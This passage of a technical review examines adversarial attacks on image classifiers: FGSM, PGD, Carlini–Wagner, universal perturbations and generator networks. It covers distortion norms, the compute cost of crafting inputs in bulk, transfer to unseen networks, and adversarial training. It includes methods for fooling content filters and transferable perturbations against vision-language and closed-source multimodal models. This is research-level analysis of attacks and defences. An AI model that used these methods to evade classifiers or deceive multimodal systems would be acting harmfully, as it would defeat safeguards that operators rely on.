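where h is the logit-difference term from their ℓ2 attack. (They print $r_i$ without the absolute value, which would leave large negative changes unpenalised.) With τ = 0.45, the penalty in the example lowers both coordinates at once, to 0.48 and 0.47.

The attacker starts with τ = 1. If every change is below τ, the attacker multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current perturbation. Otherwise the search ends. Seventeen reductions bring τ down to about 0.17. The attacker also has to find a suitable c by starting from a very small value and doubling it until the attack works.

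Despite its complexity, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack improved only modestly on repeated sign steps. With random targets on MNIST, they report an average ℓ∞ size of 0.16, compared with 0.19 for the basic iterative method when they searched for its smallest successful ε. FGSM reached only 42% of the targets, with an average size of 0.26 on those. On CIFAR-10, with the easiest target for each image, the basic iterative method found slightly smaller perturbations than their attack (0.0078 against 0.0092). They also estimated that the basic iterative method was about ten times faster.

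The basic iterative method and PGD avoid the oscillation because they enforce the ℓ∞ limit by clipping, so the attacker never differentiates the norm. The oscillation therefore comes from minimising the ℓ∞ norm through a penalty, not from iterating.

### The ℓ1 norm that is really ℓ0

The 2018 claim refers to ℓ1 because Ji and colleagues used that label for JSMA's count of changed components, which is actually the ℓ0 norm. The two norms are proportional only if every changed coordinate changes by the same amount. On Ji and colleagues' pixel scale, black and white differ by 2, so turning 112 black pixels white gives an ℓ1 norm of 224. If half of those pixels start mid-grey, the ℓ1 norm falls to 168, but the count is still 112.

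The choice between ℓ0 and ℓ1 can also change which perturbation is best. In the saturating example, the smallest successful ℓ1 perturbation is (0.125, −0.2625, 0, 0), with a size of 0.3875. An attacker minimising ℓ0 would prefer (0, −0.45, 0, 0), which also gains 0.9 and changes only one coordinate, but has a larger ℓ1 size of 0.45. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) similarly notes that image perturbations with a limited ℓ1 norm usually change few pixels, but are not guaranteed to.

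ℓ0 itself has two versions for colour images. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once, however many of its three colour values change, whereas JSMA counts each colour value separately. Changing one pixel completely is a distortion of 1 by their count and 3 by JSMA's.

The ℓ2 part of the claim fits L-BFGS, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner optimisation attack, none of which is among the survey's examples.

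### Attacks that break the pairing

The claim says "often", and there are many exceptions:

| Measure | One-step attacks | Iterative attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | FGSM, Huang's ℓ∞ step | PGD, Carlini–Wagner ℓ∞, FMN |
| ℓ2 | Fast Gradient, Huang's ℓ2 step | DeepFool, Carlini–Wagner ℓ2, DDN, FMN |
| ℓ1 | Huang's ℓ1 step | EAD, SLIDE, FMN |
| ℓ0 | | JSMA, Carlini–Wagner ℓ0, FMN |

Bhagoji and colleagues' attack on linear classifiers used ℓ2, so they introduced Fast Gradient, the ℓ2 counterpart of FGSM, to compare neural networks with linear classifiers. EAD adapts the Carlini–Wagner attack to ℓ1.

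The clearest exception is FMN, which *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, 2021) presents as a single method for all four measures, so an iterative attack evidently isn't tied to ℓ2 or a pixel count. Like DDN, FMN adjusts the distortion limit during the search, but it starts with no limit, as *HO-FMN* (2024) explains, so its early rounds are unrestricted. Pintor reports smaller perturbations and faster convergence than existing attacks under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, and comparable results under ℓ2.

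### Converting one budget into another

Because papers on the two families often use different norms, readers need a way to compare their distortion limits. For a perturbation with n coordinates,

$$\|r\|_\infty \le \|r\|_2 \le \|r\|_1 \le \sqrt{n}\,\|r\|_2 \le n\,\|r\|_\infty$$

The L1, L2 and L∞ norms of a perturbation are equal when only one coordinate changes. When all n coordinates change by the same amount, the L1 norm is √n times the L2 norm and n times the L∞ norm. No fixed factor therefore converts one norm to another, so a conversion has to start from a particular perturbation.

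Ji and colleagues limited FGSM and Huang's attack to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.25, and JSMA and its variant to 112 changed pixels. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, perturbations that use the full limits have these sizes:

| Perturbation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every pixel changes by 0.25 | 0.25 | 7 | 196 | 784 |
| 112 pixels change by 1 | 1 | 10.6 | 112 | 112 |

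The linear perturbation is smaller under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but larger under ℓ1 and ℓ0, so neither family clearly had the looser limit. If the 0.25 was applied on the linear attacks' own scale from −1 to 1, the first row becomes 0.125, 3.5, 98 and 784, and the linear attacks have the tighter limit under ℓ1 too.

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets for different norms are not equivalent. Croce and Hein give the standard limits as 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, and use 12 for ℓ1. Changing all 3,072 coordinates by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 norm of 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of 96, several times the budgets for those norms. Changing twelve coordinates by 1 each stays within the ℓ1 budget but produces an ℓ∞ norm of 1, about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit.

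### Do the norms match what people see?

For images, all these measures stand in for whether a person would notice the change. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms. Of those 27, half used them because other papers had, and a fifth assumed, without giving evidence, that the norms match human perception well.

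Sen and colleagues then tested whether any norm matched how people judge changes to a picture. If one did, every just-noticeable change would have the same size in that norm. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change until they noticed it. Some changes followed the directions computed by FGSM or PGD, and others altered a chosen set of pixels by equal amounts. After attention checks, the researchers kept the results of 42 of the 68 participants.

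None of the usual norms gave consistent sizes. These are some of the median sizes at which participants noticed a change, with colour values from 0 to 255:

| Norm | Picture | First change | Size | Second change | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | panda | FGSM | 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels | 8,928 |
| ℓ2 | macaw | PGD | 1,049 | whole image, equal amounts | 4,402 |
| ℓ∞ | cat | 8 × 12 rectangle | 35 | 101 × 101 rectangle | 12 |

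ℓ0 fails as well, because whether people notice a change to a given set of pixels depends on how strong it is.

The FGSM figure equals about 4 levels out of 255 per colour value. At that strength, the median participant could see the change to the panda, even though each colour value had changed very little.

A further comparison rules out all p-norms, $(\sum_i |r_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which include ℓ1 and ℓ2, as measures of how noticeable a change is. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in the cat picture, either around the eyes or scattered at random. At equal strength, the two changes have the same size under every p-norm. Participants noticed the change around the eyes at a median strength of 37, but the scattered change only at 62.

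Of the measures tested, the 3-norm came closest to human judgement, though it still varied considerably. It lies between ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so this result gives neither family much support. The experiment used only three photographs. Participants had seen the original and watched the change grow, which probably made them more sensitive than someone who sees only the altered image.

Other researchers agree that pixel norms are poor guides to perception. In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) built a database of human ratings of adversarial images and say that ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ don't correlate with human judgement.

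A change with a large norm can still be hard to notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which changes many pixel values but is hard for people to see. For *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), researchers altered the colours or textures of images and asked online workers to pick the real image from each pair. They chose the colour-altered images 47.6% of the time and the texture-altered ones 43.3%, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

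Researchers have proposed several replacements. In *Objective Metrics and Gradient Descent Algorithms for Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2017), Jang, Wu and Jha suggest comparing edges, spatial frequencies and the directions of brightness changes. A later measure, LPIPS, compares the features that a neural network computes from each image. In the human study in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), LPIPS with AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with people's judgements of adversarial images. LPIPS did better than ℓ2 even with an untrained network.

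This seems to conflict with Sen and colleagues, who found that network features matched human judgement badly. When participants first noticed a change to the macaw, PGD had moved the features by a median of 13.6, while scattered red dots had moved them by only 1.8. But the features came only from the last hidden layer of Inception v3, the network PGD had attacked, so a large shift is to be expected. The result is good evidence against measuring an attack with the network it targets, but weaker evidence against learned measures in general. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines whether an attacker might fool learned measures too.

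Iterative attackers can adopt perceptual measures more easily than one-step attackers, because they only need to differentiate them. One-step attackers have a simple formula for the best step under the norms, but not under perceptual measures. The iterative attack in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) can minimise ℓ1, ℓ2 or either of two perceptual measures, LPIPS and CIEDE2000. CIEDE2000 is a standard formula for how different two colours look, and people generally can't see a difference below 1 on its scale.

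### Malware features

An attacker who alters malware needs the file to keep working, but its appearance does not matter. Carlini and Wagner point out that slight changes can make a classifier label a file harmless while it remains malicious. They add that each domain needs its own distance measure, but their experiments cover only images.

Some malware classifiers use yes-or-no features, such as whether a program requests a particular permission. Every changed feature then changes by 1, so the ℓ1 norm equals the number of changed features and the ℓ2 norm is the square root of that number. The ℓ∞ norm is 1 for any change, which makes an ℓ∞ limit useless. An FGSM step that raises every feature by 0.1 gives values that no program can have. Counting changed features makes more sense, and for these features it would be correct to call the count an ℓ1 norm, as the 2018 survey does.

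Even a count may be a poor measure of the attacker's difficulty. Removing one feature could stop the malware from working, while adding fifty unused permissions might not affect how it runs. Jang and colleagues allow for such restrictions with a mask that marks the coordinates an attacker must leave unchanged. An attacker can combine a mask with any of the four measures, but has to know which features the program needs.

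## Producing adversarial inputs in large numbers

FGSM takes two passes per attempt, so a million attempts take two million passes. The same number of PGD attempts takes 20 million passes with ten rounds each and two billion with 1,000. Ji and colleagues base their claim about bulk production on this difference alone. But these totals include failed attempts, and they apply only if the attacker starts from scratch on every input.

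### Paying for failed attempts

If a share p of attempts succeed, the attacker makes 1/p attempts for each success on average, so FGSM takes 2/p passes per success. The last column compares this with ten-round PGD, on the assumption that PGD always succeeds:

| FGSM success rate | Attempts for a million successes | Passes per success | PGD's passes ÷ FGSM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 million | 2 | 10 |
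| 50% | 2 million | 4 | 5 |
| 15% | 6.7 million | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 20 million | 40 | 0.5 |

FGSM takes less computation per success than k-round PGD if its success rate is more than 1/k of PGD's. Against 1,000-round PGD, a success rate of 0.1% is enough. FGSM's advantage shrinks if the attacker also checks each candidate with another forward pass. At a 15% success rate, FGSM then takes 20 passes per success and ten-round PGD takes 21.

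On MNIST, Ji and colleagues turned 15.3% of test images into adversarial inputs with FGSM and 22.4% with Huang's attack, but 100% with either nonlinear attack. Under their limit of 112 pixels, JSMA, one of the nonlinear attacks, needs at most 112 passes (56 rounds of two passes each). FGSM needs only two, so JSMA uses up to 56 times as many passes per attempt, but less than nine times as many per success. The attacks' distortion limits use different norms, so the success rates don't compare the attacks at equal distortion. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, FGSM succeeded on 96.5% and 99.5% of images, so failures added very little computation.

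ImageNet falls in between. Kurakin and colleagues report an error rate of 63% to 69% for FGSM, which includes images the network misclassifies without an attack. FGSM therefore needs about three passes per error. Their iterative least-likely class method caused errors on more than 99% of images at ε = 16, using 40 passes per image. FGSM's advantage in passes falls from 20-fold per attempt to roughly 13-fold per error.

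So failures reduce FGSM's advantage but seldom eliminate it, provided that any image will do. They matter more to an attacker who wants to get a particular set of pictures past a content filter. FGSM is deterministic, so rerunning it on the same image with the same ε gives the same result. If the success rate is 15%, the attack will fail on the other 85% of the pictures however many times the attacker repeats it.

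The attacker can instead run FGSM on every image and ten-round PGD only on the images where FGSM fails. If FGSM succeeds on a fraction p of the images, this takes an average of 3 + 20(1 − p) passes per image, including the check for success. That is fewer than the 20 passes PGD takes alone whenever p is above 15%.

### Keeping a graphics processor busy

Pass counts also don't measure how well an attack uses the hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) performs the same operation on many numbers at once, so attackers usually run a batch of images through the network together. Running 128 images as a batch takes far less time than running them one at a time.

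FGSM works well in batches because every image needs exactly one forward and one backward pass. So does PGD with a fixed number of rounds, since all the images finish together. Attacks that stop as soon as they succeed on an image, such as JSMA and DeepFool, are harder to batch. Suppose four images in a batch need 3, 5, 8 and 56 rounds. If the program keeps all four in the batch until the last one finishes, it processes 4 × 56 = 224 image-rounds. Only 72 of these are useful, and the other 68% go to images that are already adversarial.

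The attacker can avoid this waste by replacing finished images with new ones, though this makes the code more complicated. Processing images one at a time also avoids it, but leaves most of the GPU idle.

### One perturbation for every image

All the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single vector v that changes the network's label on most images. Once an attacker has v, making another adversarial input only requires adding v to an image, with no passes through the network.

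They built v from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class. The vector starts at zero, and the attacker goes through the images in turn:

1. If adding v already changes the label of the current image, move on to the next.
2. If not, run DeepFool from the perturbed image to find the shortest extra ℓ2 perturbation that changes the label, and add it to v.
3. Project v back within the distortion limit.

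The attacker repeats the whole cycle until v changes the labels of a large enough share of the 10,000 images. A single cycle may not be enough, because an addition to v that changes one image's label can undo the change to an earlier image's label.

They then added v to the 50,000 validation images, none of which they had used to build it. With an ℓ∞ limit of 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, these are the shares of images whose label changed:

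| Network | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% |

This "fooling ratio" counts any change of label, including a change from a wrong label to the right one, so it isn't quite an error rate.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used only 500 images, fewer than one per class, to build a perturbation that changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) reports a different construction that needed only 64 images to change more than 40% of labels on every network tested.

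An attacker has little control over which wrong labels the network assigns. For GoogLeNet, the universal perturbation sent most images to a small number of dominant labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect occupy large regions of the input space. The perturbation is easier to vary, since shuffling the 10,000 images used to compute it produced nearly orthogonal vectors, with a cosine of at most 0.1 between any two.

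### Networks that generate perturbations

A universal perturbation ignores the image it is added to. To adapt the perturbation to each image without computing a gradient every time, an attacker can train a second network, a generator, that takes an image and outputs an adversarial version of it. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained generators g to minimise

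$$\beta \, \|g(x) - x\|_2 + \|f(g(x)) - y'\|_2$$

summed over the training images. Here f(g(x)) is the target network's list of class probabilities for the altered image, and y′ is its original list with the chosen class moved to the top. The first term keeps the image similar, and the second makes the target network change its answer. During training, the attacker carries derivatives back through the target network but updates only the generator's weights. After that, each new input takes one forward pass through the generator, and the attacker no longer needs the target network.

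Each ImageNet generator was trained against the classifier Inception ResNet v2 to produce images that it would assign to one of four target classes. With the best architecture, the success rate was 83.0% for binoculars, 92.1% for soccer balls, 88.1% for volcanoes and 88.2% for zebras. The generators redraw the whole image and tend to smooth edges or leave checkerboard patterns. Their training penalizes distortion but sets no fixed limit on it, so these success rates aren't comparable with those of FGSM at a given ε.

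Baluja and Fischer also trained generators to output only a perturbation, which is then added to the original image. These failed almost completely on the volcano class (success rates of 0.2% and 0.0%). On the other classes, they produced nearly the same perturbation for every image. This was close to a universal perturbation, so an attacker could have saved it once and reused it without running the generator again.

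Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a third network, a discriminator, which learns to tell altered images from real ones while the generator learns to deceive it. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to 0.3 per pixel, their method, AdvGAN, succeeded on 98.3% of attempts. Without the discriminator, the rate was 91.1%. They also timed the production of 1,000 adversarial inputs:

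| Method | Time for 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| Optimisation-based attack | more than 3 hours |
| FGSM | 0.06 seconds |
| AdvGAN, after training | less than 0.01 seconds |

At these speeds, FGSM would produce a million adversarial inputs in a minute, AdvGAN in under ten seconds and the optimisation attack in more than four months. The optimisation attack may be slower partly because it uses the GPU poorly, since Xiao and colleagues describe optimisation as handling one input at a time.

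### When the training pays for itself

The times for AdvGAN leave out training. The total computation for N inputs is

$$C(N) = F + N m$$

where F is the fixed cost, paid once, and m is the marginal cost of each further input. FGSM has F = 0 and m = 2 passes. A universal perturbation has m = 0 and a generator has an m of one generator pass, but both have a large F. A method with a fixed cost overtakes one without it at

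$$N^* = \frac{F}{m_{\text{other}} - m}$$

Baluja and Fischer trained each ImageNet generator for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 images, or 128,000 images in all. Each image requires two forward passes through the target network, one on the original and one on the altered version, and one backward pass. It also requires one forward and one backward pass through the generator, and this backward pass counts double because the generator is being trained. If a forward pass through the generator takes as much computation as one through the target, each training image takes 3 + 3 = 6 passes, so F = 768,000 and m = 1.

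| Alternative | Its passes per input | Generator overtakes it after |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 768,000 inputs |
| PGD, 10 rounds | 20 | about 40,000 inputs |
| PGD, 1,000 rounds | 2,000 | about 400 inputs |

For a million inputs, the generator takes 1.77 million passes, only 12% fewer than FGSM's 2 million. For ten million, it takes 46% fewer. A generator that needed half as much compute to run would match FGSM's total at 384,000 inputs, and one that needed twice as much would always use more than FGSM. These figures leave out the trial runs used to choose training settings.

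The break-even point also depends on how long the attacker trains the generator. In *Once a MAN*, Han, Dong and colleagues trained single-target generators for 120,000 iterations with 32 images per iteration, 30 times as many images as Baluja and Fischer used. After that much training, a generator has to produce tens of millions of inputs before its total time, including training, falls below FGSM's. The times that Xiao and colleagues report give a similar figure. AdvGAN is 0.05 to 0.06 seconds faster than FGSM per thousand inputs, so it would make up for an hour of training only after 60 to 72 million inputs. Compared with the optimisation attack, it would do so within about 330 inputs.

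Targeted attacks multiply the training needed up front, because an ordinary generator can target only one class. Han and colleagues estimate that covering the 1,000 classes of ImageNet would take 1,000 generators and 120 million training iterations. Their own generator takes the target label as a second input, which they chose at random for each image during training. One such generator covered every class after 280,000 iterations, about 430 times fewer. It succeeded in more than 98% of attempts to make the network it was trained against predict the requested class.

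DeepFool accounts for most of the one-time computation needed to build a universal perturbation. With three rounds and ten candidate classes, it needs 33 passes per image, and checking whether the current perturbation already works takes one more. One cycle through 10,000 images takes at most 340,000 passes, as many as FGSM uses for 170,000 inputs. Even after several cycles, an attacker who wants a million untargeted errors would probably need fewer passes with a universal perturbation than with FGSM.

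The 2018 claim therefore fails for very large numbers of inputs. The methods that need the least computation per additional input are ones that an attacker builds by iteration, and all three kinds (universal perturbations, transformation networks and AdvGAN) were public before Ji and colleagues' report appeared. FGSM is still the better choice for smaller numbers of inputs. It also suits a target that keeps changing, as in adversarial training, the main use of bulk crafting, because it has no setup to repeat after each change.

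### Transfer to other networks

Bulk production is most useful to an attacker if the inputs also fool networks whose gradients are unavailable. In that case, the attacker crafts them on a source network and relies on transfer. Kurakin and colleagues tested this with 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks: two copies of Inception v3 trained from different starting weights, a third with a different activation function, and Inception v4. The table gives the range over all pairs of different networks at ε = 16:

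| Attack | Passes | Transfer rate among inputs that fooled the source | Error rate on the target, all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2 | 47–59% | 45–55% |
| Basic iterative method | 40 | 30–46% | 40–51% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 40 | 9–15% | 27–35% |

FGSM transferred best by either measure, although it fooled the source network least often. The 2018 claim was fully correct in this setting. FGSM needed about four passes for each error on the target, while the basic iterative method needed 80 to 100.

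The size of FGSM's lead depends on which inputs are counted. The third column includes only images that the attack had turned from correct to incorrect on the source model. FGSM does this to fewer images, and those may be the ones that are difficult for any network. When Kurakin and colleagues counted all candidates, the basic iterative method nearly matched FGSM. The least-likely class method did even worse than its error rates suggest, since Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of unmodified images.

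Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the source network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest, develops the same idea. A one-step attack "underfits" the source network because the linear approximation is too crude over a large step. An iterative attack greedily follows the gradient into a poor local optimum that other networks don't share.

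If overfitting is the problem, an attacker can reduce it while still iterating. One of the contest's methods adds momentum to the basic iterative method. The attacker keeps a decaying sum of past gradients and steps along the sign of that sum, so a quirk in one round's gradient has less effect. An attacker can also target several source networks at once, because a perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one.

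With such changes, extra rounds can improve transfer. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) combined momentum with random alterations of the input and crafted adversarial images on Inception v3. Increasing the number of rounds from 10 to 50 raised the success rate on other undefended networks by an average of 6.9%. The 2016 result therefore applies to the iterative attacks of the time and doesn't show that one-step inputs transfer better in general.

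Perturbations that are computed once and reused on every image vary widely in how well they transfer between networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each of their universal perturbations on the five networks they hadn't used to build it. The one from VGG-19 changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels, and the one from GoogLeNet changed between 39.2% and 46.2%. An attacker could thus change roughly half the labels on an unfamiliar network with a single precomputed perturbation.

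Adversarial inputs made by generators transferred less well to other classifiers. A generator that Baluja and Fischer trained against one MNIST classifier reached its target class 82.5% of the time on that classifier, but only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time on four others, one of which differed from the first only in its starting weights. Training against three classifiers together roughly doubled the rates on the two the generator had not seen, to 34.7% and 64.1%. Han and colleagues found that attacks from their ImageNet generator transferred from VGG-16 to the closely related VGG-19 in up to 66.8% of attempts, but to ResNet-152 in at most 2.5%. Both results are for targeted attacks, which are harder than attacks that only need to change the label.

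Xiao and colleagues trained a copy of the target network from its outputs, so they did not have to rely on transfer between unrelated networks. On CIFAR-10, generators trained against a fixed copy succeeded on only 10.3% and 13.3% of attempts against two targets. The rates rose to 78.5% and 81.8% when they kept updating the copy with the target's outputs on the generator's latest images. These updates require querying the target during training, which adds to the work needed before the generator can be used.

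### Vision-language models

Many recent transfer attacks target models that take both images and text. These models often contain an image encoder from the CLIP family, which places images and their descriptions in a common space, where a picture of a dog is near the words "a photo of a dog". Because many systems use similar encoders, a perturbation that works on one encoder may affect all of those systems.

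In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) built a universal perturbation for such encoders with an ℓ∞ limit of 12/255. They repeatedly took sign steps that move the altered image's encoding away from the original's. They report that a single perturbation works on new images and datasets, on encoders they hadn't used, and on larger models that caption images or answer questions about them.

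The perturbation's success increased as the number of source encoders rose from 16 to 32 and then 64. Running all 64 at every step would take a lot of computation, so each step used only 16, which cut the passes to a quarter. The selection rule favours encoders that the perturbation doesn't yet fool, along with those it has rarely selected. Even one encoder per step was enough for the perturbation to transfer. All of this adds to the one-time computation needed to make the perturbation, but applying it to another image still takes a single addition.

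Closed-source models are harder to attack because the attacker can't inspect their encoders. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, attribute part of the difficulty to fine detail in the gradient that is specific to the source encoder. They filter out this high-frequency detail and keep the smoother part, which transfers better. This is a newer version of the overfitting explanation from 2016. According to *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), another weakness is that most targeted attacks match only a summary of the whole image to the target. The paper reports better transfer to both open and closed models when the attack matches local features too.

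Optimising a new perturbation for each image takes a lot of compute per additional image, as with any iterative method. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) instead seeks one perturbation that steers many different images towards a chosen target on closed-source models, and describes itself as the first study of this problem.

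## Adversarial training with one-step and multi-step attacks

In adversarial training, a defender attacks a network as it trains and updates it to label the perturbed inputs correctly. Each update changes the network, so old perturbations may no longer fool it, and the defender has to run the attack again on each new batch. A full training run can require millions of attacks.

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's aim as a min-max problem:

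$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + r, y) \right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, and the expectation is an average over the data. The inner maximisation is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the examples it produces. If the defender could bring the inner maximum close to zero, no perturbation within the limit would fool the network. But an attack only finds some perturbation within the limit, so the loss it reaches is a lower bound on the maximum. A defender who trains with a weak attack may reduce this bound while the true maximum stays high.

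Logistic regression has no such gap, because FGSM finds the exact maximum. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed, the inner problem then has a closed form, and the defender can minimise

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b) + \varepsilon \|w\|_1}\right)$$

without running an attack at all. (They print the formula with y also multiplying the ε term, which gives the wrong sign for the class y = −1.) Deep networks need an actual attack.

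### The cost multiplier

If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, a backward pass takes about one unit in an attack and about two in training, which also needs derivatives for the weights. An ordinary training step therefore takes about 3 units per image. A k-step attack adds about 2k units, which multiplies the computation by about 1 + 2k/3.

In practice the multiplier can be closer to k + 1. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed three kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. One of them, "free" adversarial training, gets the input gradient from the same backward pass that updates the weights, so one epoch (a pass through the training data) should take about as long as an epoch of ordinary training.

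| Method | Seconds per epoch | Ratio | 1 + 2k/3 | k + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "free" | 13.08 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| one step | 25.36 | 1.94 | 1.67 | 2 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 104.94 | 8.02 | 5.67 | 8 |

The timings fit a multiplier of k + 1, which suggests that the code also computed weight derivatives in every attack round and then discarded them. A defender can shorten training by attacking only part of each batch. Attacking half of each batch makes one-step training take 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, instead of twice as long.

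### FGSM training and label leaking

Szegedy and colleagues trained on adversarial inputs in 2013, but L-BFGS was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM made this training practical. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on the average of its loss on each original MNIST image and its loss on the FGSM version. The error rate on FGSM inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on two kinds of random noise of the same size made little difference, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

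Perturbations computed on the original network caused errors on 19.6% of images when applied to the retrained network, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by perturbations computed from the retrained network's own gradients. This looks odd in hindsight, because an attacker who has the target's gradients should do better than one who doesn't.

Kurakin and colleagues scaled the method up to ImageNet in 2016, using 50 machines. They replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with adversarial versions and drew a new ε for each one, because networks trained at a single ε resisted only that ε. For their main experiments they used a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class. These are the accuracies of their Inception v3 networks at ε = 16 on a scale of 0 to 255:

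| Attack at test time | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| one-step, least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| iterative, least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training almost eliminated the damage from one-step attacks and did nothing useful against iterative ones.

They also found that a network trained and tested with FGSM was much more accurate on adversarial images than on unmodified ones, an effect they call label leaking. The FGSM perturbation depends on the true label and is simple enough for a network to learn to recognise, so it acts as a clue to the right answer. They count an image's label as leaked if the network classifies the adversarial image correctly when the attack uses the true label, but incorrectly when it doesn't. Labels also leaked in Goodfellow's MNIST network, though only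 for 79 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3.

Label leaking disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used an iterative attack, or a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label. They recommend replacing the true label with the network's own prediction. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without true labels, and argues that any network trained on one-step inputs can show it.

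### Gradient masking

In label leaking, a network can learn from the perturbation itself. A more serious problem is that training also changes the gradient the attacker uses to compute the perturbation. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a network can reach a low loss on one-step adversarial inputs in two ways. It can resist every perturbation within the limit, or its loss can curve so sharply near x that the linear approximation gives the attacker a poor direction. The second is called gradient masking, and the training objective doesn't distinguish it from the first.

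A loss with one input coordinate is enough to show how this works. Suppose that moving the coordinate by r changes the loss by

$$2r - 0.3\sin(10r)$$

and the limit is ε = 0.3. Overall the loss rises with r, and r = 0.3 raises it by 0.56. But the slope is 2 − 3cos(10r), which is −1 at r = 0. FGSM therefore steps to r = −0.3, where the loss is 0.56 lower than at the start. A small ripple has reversed the attack. The slope has the wrong sign only within 0.084 of the starting point, so an attacker who first moved to a random point within the limit would get the right sign 72% of the time.

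Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet. They tested an ordinary Inception v3 and the version that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. The table gives error rates at ε = 16/256, where both networks misclassify 22.0% of unmodified images:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| one step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
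| two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| one step, computed on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |

On the adversarially trained network, a random first step helped the attack more than a step along the gradient. Another network's gradient also worked better than the network's own, the same unexpected result as in Goodfellow's figures. The gradient's average length rose from 0.10 to 0.17 with adversarial training, so it hadn't vanished, but it had become a poor way to choose a perturbation. The average cosine between its one-step perturbations and those of a multi-step attack fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

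Their remedy was to compute some of the perturbations on other networks, already trained and fixed, so that updating the defended network's weights couldn't degrade those gradients. An Inception ResNet v2 trained this way had a worst-case error rate of 27.0% on transferred attacks, compared with 34.5% for ordinary one-step adversarial training. The defender can compute the fixed networks' gradients in advance, which reduces the computation per batch, though training took more epochs to converge. The networks remained vulnerable to iterative white-box attacks.

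### PGD training

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained networks on PGD inputs, which takes more computation but solves the inner problem better. Small irregularities in the loss near x affect PGD less because it computes gradients at many points, most of them away from x. Their networks were over 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist such attacks than to classify unmodified images.

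The 46% is much lower than the 74% that Kurakin and colleagues reported on a harder dataset, but it held up against iterative attacks. They had also tried iterative training on ImageNet, but it didn't help, and they suspected that they needed a much larger network.

The computation required for PGD training was a serious obstacle. When Wong and colleagues ran Mądry's CIFAR-10 code on their own hardware, training took about 83 hours. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which describes itself as the first work to scale PGD training to ImageNet, used 53 machines with one graphics card each.

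### One-step training with random starts

By 2020, most researchers had written off FGSM training. Wong and colleagues revived it with a small change. The defender starts each perturbation at a random point within the ℓ∞ limit, takes one sign step of about 1.25ε, and clips the result. The random start takes no extra passes. They trained CIFAR-10 networks for ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 rounds of PGD, restarted ten times:

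| Training attack | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy on unmodified images | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from x | 0.00% | 85.18% | 12.4 |
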